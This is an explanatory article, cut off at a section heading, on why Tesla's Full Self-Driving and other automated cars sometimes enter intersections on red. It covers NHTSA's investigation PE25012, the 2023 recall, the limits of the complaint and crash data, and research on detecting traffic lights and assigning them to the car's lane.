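# Why automated cars run red lights: perception, training and responsibility

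## Traffic signals, learned driving and the levels of automation

In late May 2025, a Tesla Model Y on a trip from Safety Harbor, Florida, driving under the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, stopped at a red light for about 45 seconds. It then accelerated into the intersection while the light was still red. There was no cross traffic and no collision.

vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11664345* (2025) reproduces the owner's account of the event, which nobody has independently verified. The owner had sent it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. It is one of 44 complaints in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), a list attached to an investigation of Tesla's software that the agency opened that October. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance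 system: it steers, brakes and accelerates while a person in the driver's seat supervises.

Running a red light means crossing the stop line while the signal for the vehicle's movement is red, either by failing to stop or by starting too early. Human drivers do it often. When software does it, the error may be an ordinary driving mistake that more data and better sensors gradually reduce, or it may be a different kind of failure.

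Most driving errors, such as following too closely or drifting toward the edge of a lane, are matters of degree, and a small correction fixes them. A car cannot partly obey a red light, however, and drivers with a green light assume that everyone facing red will stay put. Still, a car that misreads a lamp may simply have made a perception error like any other. The Florida event is harder to explain that way. The car was first in line, so it was not just queuing behind another vehicle, and it had behaved correctly for most of a minute before it moved.

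### The signal cycle and the violation

A traffic signal lets traffic from different directions use the same patch of road at different times. Each movement, such as going straight or turning left, gets a green light, then a yellow that warns of the coming red, then red. Before the cross street gets its green, most US signals hold every approach at red, commonly for a second or two, so that vehicles already in the intersection can clear it. This is called the all-red interval. The cross street then goes through the same sequence, and the cycle repeats. Larger intersections add separate phases for turns, so two cars side by side can face different colors at the same instant. For this reason, red-light running is defined by the signal for the vehicle's own movement.

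The stop line is the white bar painted across the lane ahead of the crosswalk. Where there is no line, drivers must generally stop before the crosswalk or, if there is no crosswalk either, before the intersection. In most US states a driver may legally enter the intersection on yellow. *Red light running*, Hu's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, counts a violation when a vehicle enters after the signal has turned red. A driver who is already in the intersection when the light changes, such as one waiting to turn left, has not run the light. A driver who turns right on red without first coming to a complete stop may have run it, and one who turns right on red where a sign forbids it has. Many camera programs allow a grace period of up to half a second, so they miss some violations.

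The danger of running a red light depends heavily on how late the car enters. If it crosses the line half a second after the change, the all-red interval is still holding back cross traffic. If it sets off 45 seconds into the red, the cross street may well have a green light and vehicles moving at full speed. Hu reports that after Arlington, Virginia, introduced cameras, violations by human drivers fell most among the latest entries, which are also more likely to end in a crash.

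### Human red-light running

Human drivers set a poor baseline for automated cars. In 2023, the latest year for which Hu gives figures, 1,086 people in the United States died in crashes that involved red-light running, and more than 135,000 were injured. Half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles hit by the red-light runners.

Violations are far more common than crashes. At five busy intersections in Fairfax, Virginia, researchers in the 1990s counted an average of three violations per hour at each intersection, and a later analysis of 19 intersections in four states found a similar rate of 3.2 per hour. In a 2023 telephone survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 81% of respondents called it very or extremely dangerous to drive through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely, but 27% said they had done so in the past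 30 days. In fatal multi-vehicle crashes, red-light runners were more likely than the other drivers to be young, male, speeding or drunk, and less likely to hold a valid license.

When Philadelphia lengthened its yellow lights by about a second, red-light violations fell by 36%. When the city then added cameras, the remaining violations fell by 96%. A fair share of human red-light running therefore seems to come from drivers who reach the intersection as the yellow runs out, and who stop more often if they have more time or expect a ticket. Neither measure seems likely to have helped in Florida, because a longer yellow makes no difference to a car that has already stopped, and a fine deters only a driver who considers the risk of getting one.

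None of these figures is a rate per mile or per red light encountered, so they cannot show whether a given automated system runs red lights more or less often than people do. They do show that a system could sometimes run red lights and still match the average human driver. Whether that would be good enough depends partly on whether the system and the human are making the same error.

### How driving software is built

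Driving software comes in two broad designs. A modular system divides the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the scene, including vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and the signal state, which is what a traffic light shows at that moment. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path and a speed. The stages may contain trained neural networks, but engineers can read the data that passes between them. If perception classifies the car's own light as red, a hand-written rule in the planner can set the target speed at the stop line to zero. After a violation, engineers can check whether perception misclassified the light or the planner mishandled a correct classification.

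In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data into a planned path. Programmers don't write the step from "red" to "stop"; if the network has such a step, it learned it during training and stores it across millions of numerical weights. Developers often also train the network to produce readable outputs, such as a picture of the traffic light on the driver's screen. These outputs help, but the path need not depend on them, so a car could in principle display a red light while planning to drive through it. Many designs fall in between, combining a learned driving policy (software in which a trained network, rather than hand-written rules, chooses the path and speed) with conventional checks that can overrule it.

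Training such a policy usually starts with imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did. The recordings pair the sensor data *o* at some moment with the path *a* that the human driver then took. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the average of *d*(π_θ(*o*), *a*) over all the recordings, where π_θ(*o*) is the path that the network proposes and *d* measures how far apart two paths are. A network trained this way stops at red lights because the recorded drivers mostly did, and it learns when to move off from them too. The formula doesn't include the traffic code, so the network learns the code only through the drivers' habits unless the developers add it some other way.

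### The levels of automation

Levels of automation describe how much of the driving a system does, regardless of how it was built. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sets out the six standard levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The levels are based on two concepts, the dynamic driving task and the fallback. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the vehicle and the road, and deciding when to turn or change lanes, according to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association. The fallback is whoever must take over that work when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle.

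Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for red lights. The table follows the plain-language definitions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which adopt SAE's.

| Level | Who performs the dynamic driving task | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road and responds to it | The human, at every moment |
| 3 | The system, within set conditions | The human, when the system asks |
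| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system itself |

At Level 2, the human must still watch the traffic lights, however consistently the software recognizes red lights and brakes for them. At Level 3, the system takes over that task while it is driving, but the human must be ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, the people in the car are passengers, and the system must bring the car to a safe state without their help if something goes wrong.

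A level describes how a design divides the work of driving, not how well the system drives. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), yet the Florida owner said it performed well for "98% of the journey" on a trip of about two hours. Conversely, under the agency's definitions, a prototype that its developer intends for Level 4 counts as an automated driving system even while a safety operator sits behind the wheel. The levels also don't determine who is liable after a violation, which the law decides separately.

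### Who investigates

Police enforce traffic law against drivers, while NHTSA's authority covers vehicles and their equipment, including driving software. The agency can act when it finds a safety defect. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, NHTSA's booklet for owners, defines this as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. One car running one red light does not meet that test unless it is evidence of a problem shared by other cars of the same design. A shared problem is easy to suspect with software, since every car on the same version runs the same network.

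An investigation starts with screening, in which NHTSA staff read owners' complaints, manufacturers' data, tips and social media posts, and weigh the number and severity of the reports against how many vehicles are on the road and for how long. No fixed number of complaints triggers the next step, a preliminary evaluation, which the agency aims to finish within eight months, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Investigators send the manufacturer a formal request for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla, asks for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, covering how the system classified the signal, whether that classification conflicted with map data, what the system planned to do, what it showed the driver, and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. With those records, investigators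 could begin to distinguish a misread light from a bad decision. NHTSA also asks for every relevant software change and whether Tesla intends to file a recall to cover it, which is a sensible question because Tesla can change how its cars behave during the investigation.

A preliminary evaluation ends when NHTSA closes the case, the manufacturer recalls the vehicles, or NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a longer technical study with a target of 18 months. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this analysis as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. Investigations can take longer than their targets. For example, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility in October 2024 and did not upgrade it until March 2026, about 17 months later.

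If the investigators conclude that a defect exists, they present the evidence to a panel of experts from across the agency. If the panel agrees, they send the manufacturer a recall request letter. A manufacturer that refuses may face a recall order, which it can challenge in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof. According to the booklet, manufacturers make most recall decisions voluntarily, before the agency is involved. Whoever starts the recall, the manufacturer must fix the defect at no charge to the owner.

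Owners don't have to file complaints, so NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (Level 3 and above) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to a hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is struck. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. They don't have to report minor Level 2 crashes. A company that fails to comply risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

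The order covers crashes, and a crash requires physical impact. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11651551* (2025), an owner described a Model Y that was waiting at a red light to turn left in March 2025, then drove through it and forced cross traffic to brake hard. Because nobody collided, the order did not require Tesla to report the event. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency declined to add near misses on the ground that they would increase the burden on industry, and said it also relies on complaints and media reports.

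That choice makes it harder to compare software with human drivers. Researchers can count human violations at the roadside, whether or not they cause a crash, but when an automated car runs a red light without hitting anything, the event enters the federal record mainly if someone in the car or a journalist reports it.

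## Recorded cases of automated cars entering on red

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD (PE25012) on October 7, 2025. It covers every Tesla that has ever had FSD (Supervised) or the earlier FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566 cars, and concerns traffic violations in general, including running red lights. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the case, counts 58 reports: 44 complaints from the public, 11 crash reports that Tesla filed under the Standing General Order, and three press articles. Together they describe 14 crashes and 23 injured people, but no deaths.

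### How many of the reports concern red lights

The investigators grouped the reports by the kind of violation:

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Press articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering on red, or showing the wrong signal state | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
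| All reports | 44 | 11 | 3 |

The columns don't add up to their totals, because some reports allege more than one violation and at least two complaints fit none of these groups.

Red lights figure in 25 of the 58 reports (about 43%) and in a higher share of the crash reports, six of 11. According to NHTSA, in each of those six a Tesla with FSD engaged approached a red signal, continued into the intersection and collided with other motor vehicles. Four of the six crashes injured someone. Six is a small number, but one would expect a higher share among crashes because a car that enters on red is likely to meet cross traffic. The 25 reports may describe fewer than 25 events, because a driver could have complained about a crash that Tesla also reported.

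### Three patterns

The complaints about red lights describe three patterns, and NHTSA gives only a combined total for them. In one pattern, the car does not stop, or does not stop fully. One driver complained to NHTSA (2025) that in April 2025 FSD kept going at about 70 mph, without slowing, as the car approached an intersection with red lights.

In another pattern, the car stops correctly and then moves off while the light is still red. The Florida car that waited 45 seconds did this, and so did the Model Y waiting to turn left in March 2025. NHTSA reports that in at least some of the six crashes, the car also appeared to have come to a complete stop first. These events bear directly on the investigation's central question of whether FSD can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to supervise it.

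The remaining complaints concern what the car detects and shows on its screen. A Houston driver told the agency in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", in a complaint quoted by Insurance Journal. The driver wrote that the car drove through red lights and stopped at green ones, and that Tesla staff had seen this on a test drive. If the account is right, the car was probably misreading the lamps or reading those for another lane, because a car that merely disregarded red would have no reason to stop at green.

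A complaint can fall into this last group even if the car never crossed the stop line, because a wrong color on the screen is enough. So at most 18 of the complaints describe a car entering on red.

Whether a car stopped before entering on red is not enough to identify the cause. A car that drives straight through may have missed the light, or it may have classified the light correctly and still failed to brake. A car that stops and then leaves may have seen the red light and made a bad decision, or it may have taken the next lane's green arrow for its own, which would be an error of perception. NHTSA's opening document lists FSD's ability to detect signals, to display them and to respond to them as three things still to assess, so press accounts that credit the investigators with a finding about the cause go beyond it.

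Some of those who complained also said that as the car approached the red light, FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

### The intersection in Joppa, Maryland

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Before opening the case, NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded from this and other preparatory work that the problem "may be repeatable". The agency does not say how many incidents happened there, or whether anyone reproduced the error on purpose. It says Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection, but does not describe the action.

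The cluster of incidents at Joppa is the best evidence in the file that something other than chance is involved. If FSD ran red lights at random, with some small probability at each one, several incidents at the same intersection would be surprising. The cluster suggests that some feature of the site triggers the error. This could be the position of the lamps, their angle to the lane, or an error in the map data the car uses. The cluster could also arise because an unusual number of Teslas pass through with FSD engaged, and NHTSA has published no traffic figures that would rule this out.

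Tesla's fix in Joppa, Maryland, may have corrected a fault peculiar to that location, such as a wrongly mapped signal. Or it may have patched a general weakness in only one place, in which case other intersections with the same feature would still cause trouble. Complaints also came from Florida and Houston, so the Maryland fix cannot account for all the recorded cases.

### What NHTSA asked for, and when

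By December 3, 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla its formal request for information, the agency's file had grown to 80 reports, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. NHTSA did not break these down by type of violation, so the number involving red lights is unknown. It also included railroad crossings in its definition of the alleged defect, alongside red lights, wrong-way driving and lane use. The definition includes attempted violations, so it covers cases in which the driver supervising the system brakes in time to prevent a violation.

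Much of NHTSA's request concerns how much driving FSD had done. The agency asked for equipped cars' monthly mileage through November 2025, with FSD engaged and not engaged. For each incident, it wanted the FSD version, the version of the map data for that location, and the time between any alert and the violation. It also asked Tesla to assess the causes and explain how the system handles a conflict between the map and what the cameras detect. That explanation could be particularly helpful in a case like Joppa.

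Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on ten of the 11 questions, and NHTSA agreed to extend the deadline to February 23. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records Tesla's reasons. Tesla was answering two other NHTSA requests at the same time, which it called unduly burdensome, and part of the period had fallen over the holidays. It had also searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation, and a person still had to read 8,313 of the results. Tesla said this would take another five weeks at about 300 a day.

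Tesla told the agency that a large number of the 8,313 records its search returned had nothing to do with a violation. The number remaining after the review would be much more informative, because it would show how many reports Tesla holds that never reached NHTSA.

Answering the detailed questions about each incident required that review, and Tesla expected to complete ten incidents a week. At that pace, the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks, and a few hundred incidents would take most of a year. Tesla said in advance that it would need a second extension for this part.

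In March Tesla obtained a further extension, to April 13, to answer two questions, one about its tests and analyses of the alleged defect and one about its changes to the software. NHTSA's second extension memo, dated March 4, 2026, records an agreement that this material would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the investigation also covers FSD Beta. The narrower scope presumably makes the work manageable, but it leaves out the versions covered by an earlier recall, and so part of the history of how Tesla has tried to make the software obey signals.

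According to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation on September 2, 2026, almost 11 months after it opened, and had not led to a recall. NHTSA aims to finish such evaluations within eight months. Headlines about an "upgraded" FSD investigation refer to the separate case on poor visibility, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

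### The 2023 recall

NHTSA had objected to FSD's behavior at intersections once before. On January 25, 2023, it told Tesla that it had concerns about FSD Beta in four road situations and asked the company to file a recall. Tesla filed it three weeks later. Recall 23V-085 covered 362,758 cars, and Tesla said all of them had the defect because they either had the software or were about to receive it.

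Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the four situations. FSD Beta could travel or turn through certain intersections during a "stale yellow", which usually means a yellow that has been showing for some time. Another situation involved how long the car stood still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around. The other two involved the car's speed in zones where the limit changes and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. In each case, Tesla wrote, the car could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers might intervene.

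NHTSA (2023) described the signal fault more bluntly, as entering the intersection on a steady yellow without due caution. Most states do not treat this as running a red light, but a small timing error can make a car that enters late in the yellow cross the line on red instead.

The fault does not explain why a car that has already stopped, like the one in Florida, would then enter on red, so even a complete fix for stale yellows could leave that behavior unchanged.

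Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air software update. It wrote in its report that the update would improve how FSD Beta handled the four situations, but left the cause of the defect blank. The company said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 possibly related warranty claims from May 2019 to September 2022 and knew of no injuries or deaths.

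This episode is relevant to the current case in two ways. First, NHTSA raised its concerns during its regular contact with Tesla and had a recall within a month, without first conducting an engineering analysis. A manufacturer that is willing to file can evidently shorten the process a great deal, even if it disputes the reasons for the recall. Second, one of the four behaviors, driving straight on from a turn-only lane, appears again in the reports that NHTSA collected in 2025. The remedy did not necessarily fail, since a later version could have reintroduced the error, and the rate may have fallen in between. But the reports suggest that an update can improve a behavior without eliminating the error.

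### What a driver alleges and what the car recorded

Most of the complaints in PE25012 are one person's description of a few seconds of driving. Such a description can fall far short of establishing a cause, as a lawsuit from Kirkland, Washington, illustrates. According to Carscoops' *Family Sues Tesla After Model X Allegedly Surged Through Red Light* (2026), a man was waiting at a red light on June 29, 2023, with his 14-year-old daughter in the car. The family alleges that their 2023 Model X suddenly accelerated into the intersection, violently enough to burst its tires, and struck a curb. It hit no other vehicle, but the family says that both of them were injured.

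The complaint blames Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system. It alleges that the system failed to hold the car at the light, accelerated without input from the driver, and prevented him from regaining control with the brake or steering wheel. But the driver also says he paid about $15,000 extra for the technology. Carscoops points out that Tesla has never charged that much for Autopilot, though it has for FSD. So it isn't clear from the public account which system the family means, or whether it was on.

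On the surface this resembles the Florida complaint, in which a car also stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection. The car's records could show that the two events had different causes. If the accelerator was pressed hard and the brake wasn't touched, the driver probably hit the wrong pedal. If a driver-assistance system was engaged, no foot was on the accelerator and the software commanded the car to speed up, the family's account is largely right. If no such system was engaged and nobody touched the accelerator, that would point to a fault elsewhere in the car. The public account includes none of these data.

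There is some reason to take the first possibility seriously. Carscoops reports that NHTSA once reviewed 118 incidents behind complaints of sudden acceleration in Teslas. In the crashes with event data, the agency attributed the acceleration to drivers pressing the wrong pedal and found no evidence of a vehicle fault. That finding concerned sudden acceleration in general, so it does not establish what happened in Kirkland. But a car bursting its tires as it leaves a red light sounds more like those incidents than like a driving policy treating red as green. A car driven by such a policy would probably pull away at an ordinary pace.

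Records have contradicted an allegation before. In June 2026 the family of a woman who died when a Tesla crashed into her home sued the company and the driver (ABC News, *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026). The next month investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent US agency that examines serious accidents, confirmed that the driver in a fatal crash, apparently the same one, had overridden FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

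Logs can also support a claim that driver assistance was engaged. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. Neither case involved a traffic light, but both depended on data recorded by the car that no bystander could have supplied. A log showing that a system was engaged does not by itself explain why the car failed to stop.

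The incident timelines that NHTSA requested are important because a complaint usually establishes only that a driver believed FSD was engaged and saw the car enter on red. The driver is well placed to know the color of the light but not what the software detected.

### What the counts leave out

PE25012 contains no rates. Dividing the 25 red-light reports by 2.88 million cars gives about one report per 115,000 cars, but this figure means very little because the 2.88 million are cars that have had FSD at some time, including on a free trial, and some of their owners may hardly use it. The number of reports also depends on how many people bother to file one.

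A meaningful rate would divide the number of red-light entries by the number of red lights that cars encountered with FSD engaged, but the second number is not public. The mileage that NHTSA requested would help, but it is an imperfect substitute because a few miles of city streets can have more traffic lights than a hundred miles of freeway.

Complaints are also self-selected. A driver whose car creeps over the line at an empty intersection may not report it, while a frightened driver with a child in the back seat is more likely to complain. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. They rose from 44 to 62 in the eight weeks after the investigation opened, for which there are at least three possible explanations: new incidents, old incidents that people reported once they heard of the case, and older complaints that investigators found when they searched again. The press articles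 are an even odder sample. When it opened the investigation, NHTSA cited a year-long MotorTrend review of a car, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a Forbes test drive.

The law requires crash reports, so they depend less on who chooses to file one, but they capture only the violations that ended in a collision. They may also be incomplete. Three days after it opened PE25012, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about a separate audit. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) states that staff had identified numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had taken place several months or more earlier. If late filing was common, a count on any given day omits crashes that had already happened. A report also shows only that FSD was engaged during the crash or shortly before, not that it caused the crash.

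Tesla keeps changing the software. It updated FSD the same week the investigation became public, according to Insurance Journal. The reports go back to at least 2024, so they describe a series of different systems, all called FSD. They show which errors are possible, but not whether those errors are still as common or have become rarer.

FSD operates under driver supervision, and drivers presumably brake in time to prevent many violations. The entries that still occur are only the software failures that drivers did not prevent, so they understate how often the software alone would run a red light. How much they understate it depends on how well drivers supervise.

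PE25012 covers only Teslas with FSD. NHTSA has been reviewing Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, separately. The file does not compare Teslas with the robotaxis Waymo and Zoox operate or with driver assistance from Chinese carmakers, and it does not show that those companies' cars always stop at red lights. Waymo has also had difficulties with signals, including during a blackout.

### Tesla's safety figures

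Tesla responds to safety concerns by citing its crash rate. According to company figures reported by Sina, cars had driven more than ten billion miles worldwide on FSD by May 2026, with one major collision for every 5.3 million miles. Tesla says this is better than the average for human drivers.

Critics object that the comparison mixes different kinds of driving. People tend to use driver assistance on simple roads such as freeways, while the human average includes city streets, night driving and bad weather. A system could therefore look safer than people merely because it drove more of the easy miles. Critics also point to NHTSA's audit, since any crash missing from the record would make the crash rate look lower than it is. Both objections concern how Tesla measures safety, and neither shows that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver. Testing that would require comparing crashes on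 the same kinds of road in similar conditions.

A more basic limitation is that the figure counts only major collisions, so it leaves out cars that run a red light without hitting anyone. It would not include the Florida event, and even the six red-light crashes that NHTSA identified would barely change an average over billions of miles. Tesla's overall collision rate could therefore be accurate, and even lower than the human rate, while its cars ran red lights more often than people do. The figure also covers FSD under human supervision, and the supervisors may have prevented many collisions that the software would otherwise have caused.

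## How a car reads a traffic light

An investigator has to know the steps between the traffic light and the car's planned path, and how each one fails, to tell a misread light from a bad decision.

A modular system typically reads a traffic light in five steps. It finds the traffic lights in the camera image, classifies the color and any arrow, works out which light governs the car's movement, combines the results from successive images, and passes a signal state and a stop-line position to the planner. The system relies almost entirely on cameras because lidar (laser ranging) cannot tell red from green and few signals broadcast their state by radio. These steps can fail when a light is dark or blocked, but they can also fail when the signal is working normally.

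### Finding the lights

The detector takes a camera image and outputs a box around each traffic light it finds, with a confidence score for each box. It can miss a light, or detect one where there is only an object of similar shape.

The main difficulty is that traffic lights are small in the camera image. An object's width in pixels is roughly *f* × *W* / *Z*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *W* is the object's real width and *Z* is its distance. The US signal standard, reproduced in *Part 4E Traffic Control Signal Indications*, requires 12-inch (30 cm) lenses for all arrows. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, such a lens at 100 m is 2,000 × 0.3 / 100 = 6 pixels wide. It covers about 28 pixels in an image that may contain two million.

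A car must recognise a red light early enough to brake gently. In *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) found that professional drivers slow down at about 1 m/s² for a distant red light. At that rate, a car needs 96 m to stop from 50 km/h, the German urban limit, and about 200 m from 45 mph, a common speed on larger American roads. At 200 m, the traffic light's lens is only 3 pixels wide in the camera image. The car can decide later if it brakes harder, but this is less comfortable and makes a rear-end collision more likely.

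A longer camera lens makes a traffic light look larger but narrows the view. The research car that Polley and colleagues drove in Karlsruhe, Germany, therefore has three forward cameras, with horizontal fields of view of 31, 61 and 106 degrees. Based on those angles and the image sizes, a 30 cm signal light 100 m away would appear about 10 pixels wide in the telephoto image and 5 in the medium one. Within 10 m of the intersection, the software swaps the telephoto camera for the wide-angle one, because European signals often stand right beside the stop line, outside a normal camera's view at that distance. *Traffic Light Perception*, a document on an older version of Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, describes a similar two-camera arrangement.

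Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP50), which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Both false alarms and misses lower the score, and rare classes count as much as common ones, so it is a much stricter measure than the share of lights found. On ATLAS, a dataset of 33,044 images labeled with 25 combinations of color and arrow, the best detectors reached 0.72. Most of the labeled lights are about four pixels wide.

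Detectors also do much worse on roads and cameras they have not been trained on. In *TLD-READY*, Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on the DriveU dataset of German traffic lights. It scored 0.61 on other DriveU images and 0.28 on images from the group's own car. After further training on local images, the score rose to 0.959 on a separate drive in a different season. Training on local images appears to fix most of the problem, but a carmaker has to collect them everywhere it sells cars.

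Some of the measured error comes from mistakes in the labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, points to an unlabeled red arrow in LISA, a widely used American dataset, and to a light whose label changes from one image to the next. When a detector correctly finds an unlabeled light, the detection is counted as an error.

### Classifying color and arrow

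Next, the software classifies the image inside each box. A full description includes more than color. For each signal head, a single cluster of lamps, the driving dataset *CASCADE* (2026) records the color, the shape (round or an arrow) and the mode (fixed, flashing or off).

Color is the easiest part of a traffic light to read. The dataset *AnchorReasoning* (2026) labels lights using a simple rule, with no neural network, that checks the hue of each light's brightest pixels. The rule agreed with human labels for 97.81% of 11,318 lights. It is less reliable for yellow because the hue ranges for red and yellow overlap, and *AnchorReasoning* relies on the automatic labels only for red and green. The test used lights that had already been outlined, so the figure doesn't account for lights that a detector would miss.

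Arrows are harder to recognize than colors because an arrow inside a six-pixel disc is only a few dark pixels. On DriveU, one of the detectors that Polley and colleagues (2024) tested scored 0.74 when only the color had to be right, and 0.59 when the arrow did too. The people who labeled ATLAS could not always make out distant arrows either, and looked them up in later images or on Google Street View. Detectors also fail on shapes missing from their training data. In one street scene with combined arrows, such as straight-and-right, the 2024 detector reported a round light and a plain straight arrow.

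Misreading a traffic light's shape can be as dangerous as misreading its color. If the software mistakes a green left arrow for a round green light, the signal appears to permit driving straight on.

### Assigning a light to the car's lane

A car can read the color of every traffic light correctly and still run a red because it follows the wrong light. Working out which visible light governs the car's own lane and movement is called signal assignment, or relevance estimation. Many lights are usually visible at once. The *VZC Traffic Light Dataset* (2025) contains 25,624 labeled lights in about 3,000 images of US intersections, an average of between eight and nine per image.

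Three situations cause much of the trouble. The first is a turn arrow next to the car's own signal. A car waiting to go straight may face a red light while the lane to its left has a green arrow a few meters away. The second is a pair of closely spaced intersections, where the farther signal may be green while the nearer one is red. If the signals are 60 m and 120 m away, their lenses are 10 and 5 pixels wide under the assumptions above, so the software may well read both. The third is an angled or curved road. Where two roads meet at a sharp angle, lamps meant for the other road partly face the car, and on a curve the light in the middle of the image may belong to a different approach.

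Better cameras do little for any of these problems, and a sharper image may even make them worse by bringing the next intersection's signal into range. The small size of the lamps in the image is unlikely to explain why some cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the intersection, because the lamps look large from the stop line. A wrong assignment would fit better, since a car that had matched the neighboring signal to its own lane would leave when that signal turned green. Nobody has published evidence that this happened.

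Researchers have studied assignment less than detection. Trinci, Magistri and colleagues (2026), in *Color Is Not Enough*, call assignment an under-explored challenge, and they built the VZC dataset because few other datasets mark which lights are relevant. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists 19 representative studies of traffic-light perception and classifies two of them under relevance, although a few of the others touch on it.

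#### Assignment from the image alone

The crudest method is to obey the largest and topmost light in the image. This often fails at complex intersections, according to *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025). For example, Polley and colleagues (2025) found in their own tests that the method could select an overhead light instead of a closer one meant for the car's lane.

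A better clue is the arrows painted on the road, which are large and lie directly in front of the car. Polley and colleagues (2024) detect those arrows, estimate which of them belong to the car's lane, and match them to the arrows on the traffic lights. If the lane has a right arrow but no light does, the software uses the round light. When the car is too close to the stop line for the markings to be visible, or other vehicles cover them, the software uses the arrows it detected earlier. On DriveU, the method identified which road arrows were relevant with 96% accuracy. It performed poorly on the group's own car, because the part that estimates relevance had learned where arrows appear in images from a different camera.

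The most detailed recent test comes from Zhejiang University and the carmaker BYD. In *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labeled front-camera images of intersections with the color and permission (go or stop) that applied to driving straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn. They trained a small network to predict all of these labels directly from a single image. On one of the benchmark's two subsets, the network gave the right color for 90.2% of the movements and got everything right in 80.3% of the images.

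The errors that matter most are hidden in those averages. A "false go" is a movement that the signal forbids and the software permits, and the false-go rate is the share of forbidden movements for which this happens. The false-stop rate is the reverse. Zou and colleagues ran several other methods on the same images:

| Method | Go/stop accuracy | False go | False stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' network | 93.6% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
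| General image classifier (Swin-Tiny) | 92.7% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Matching of arrow shapes, after *TLD-READY* | 91.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| Predicted links between lanes and lights (TopoPoint) | 86.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% |
| Multimodal model without special training (Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) | 62.5% | 1.3% | 48.8% |

An accuracy of 93.6% is compatible with a false-go rate of 13.7% because most of the correct answers are "go". The figures imply that only about 24% of the labeled movements were forbidden, so a program that always answered "go" would score about 76%. The share is low partly because the benchmark counts a movement with no signal of its own, such as many right turns, as permitted. Nemotron (last row) almost never permits a forbidden movement, but only because it forbids nearly half of the permitted ones.

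TopoPoint did poorly even though it was designed for this problem. It reconstructs the lanes, links traffic lights to them, and then works out whether the car may go, so an error at any step carries through to the result. It produced many false goes and few false stops, which suggests that it tends to output "go" when it misses the link between a light and a lane.

These rates show that assignment remains much harder than color in 2026, even with training aimed at it. They don't measure how often a car would run red lights, because the methods worked from one image at a time, with no map or memory of earlier images, and the test covered all four movements, including those the car was not going to make.

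#### How a detailed map helps

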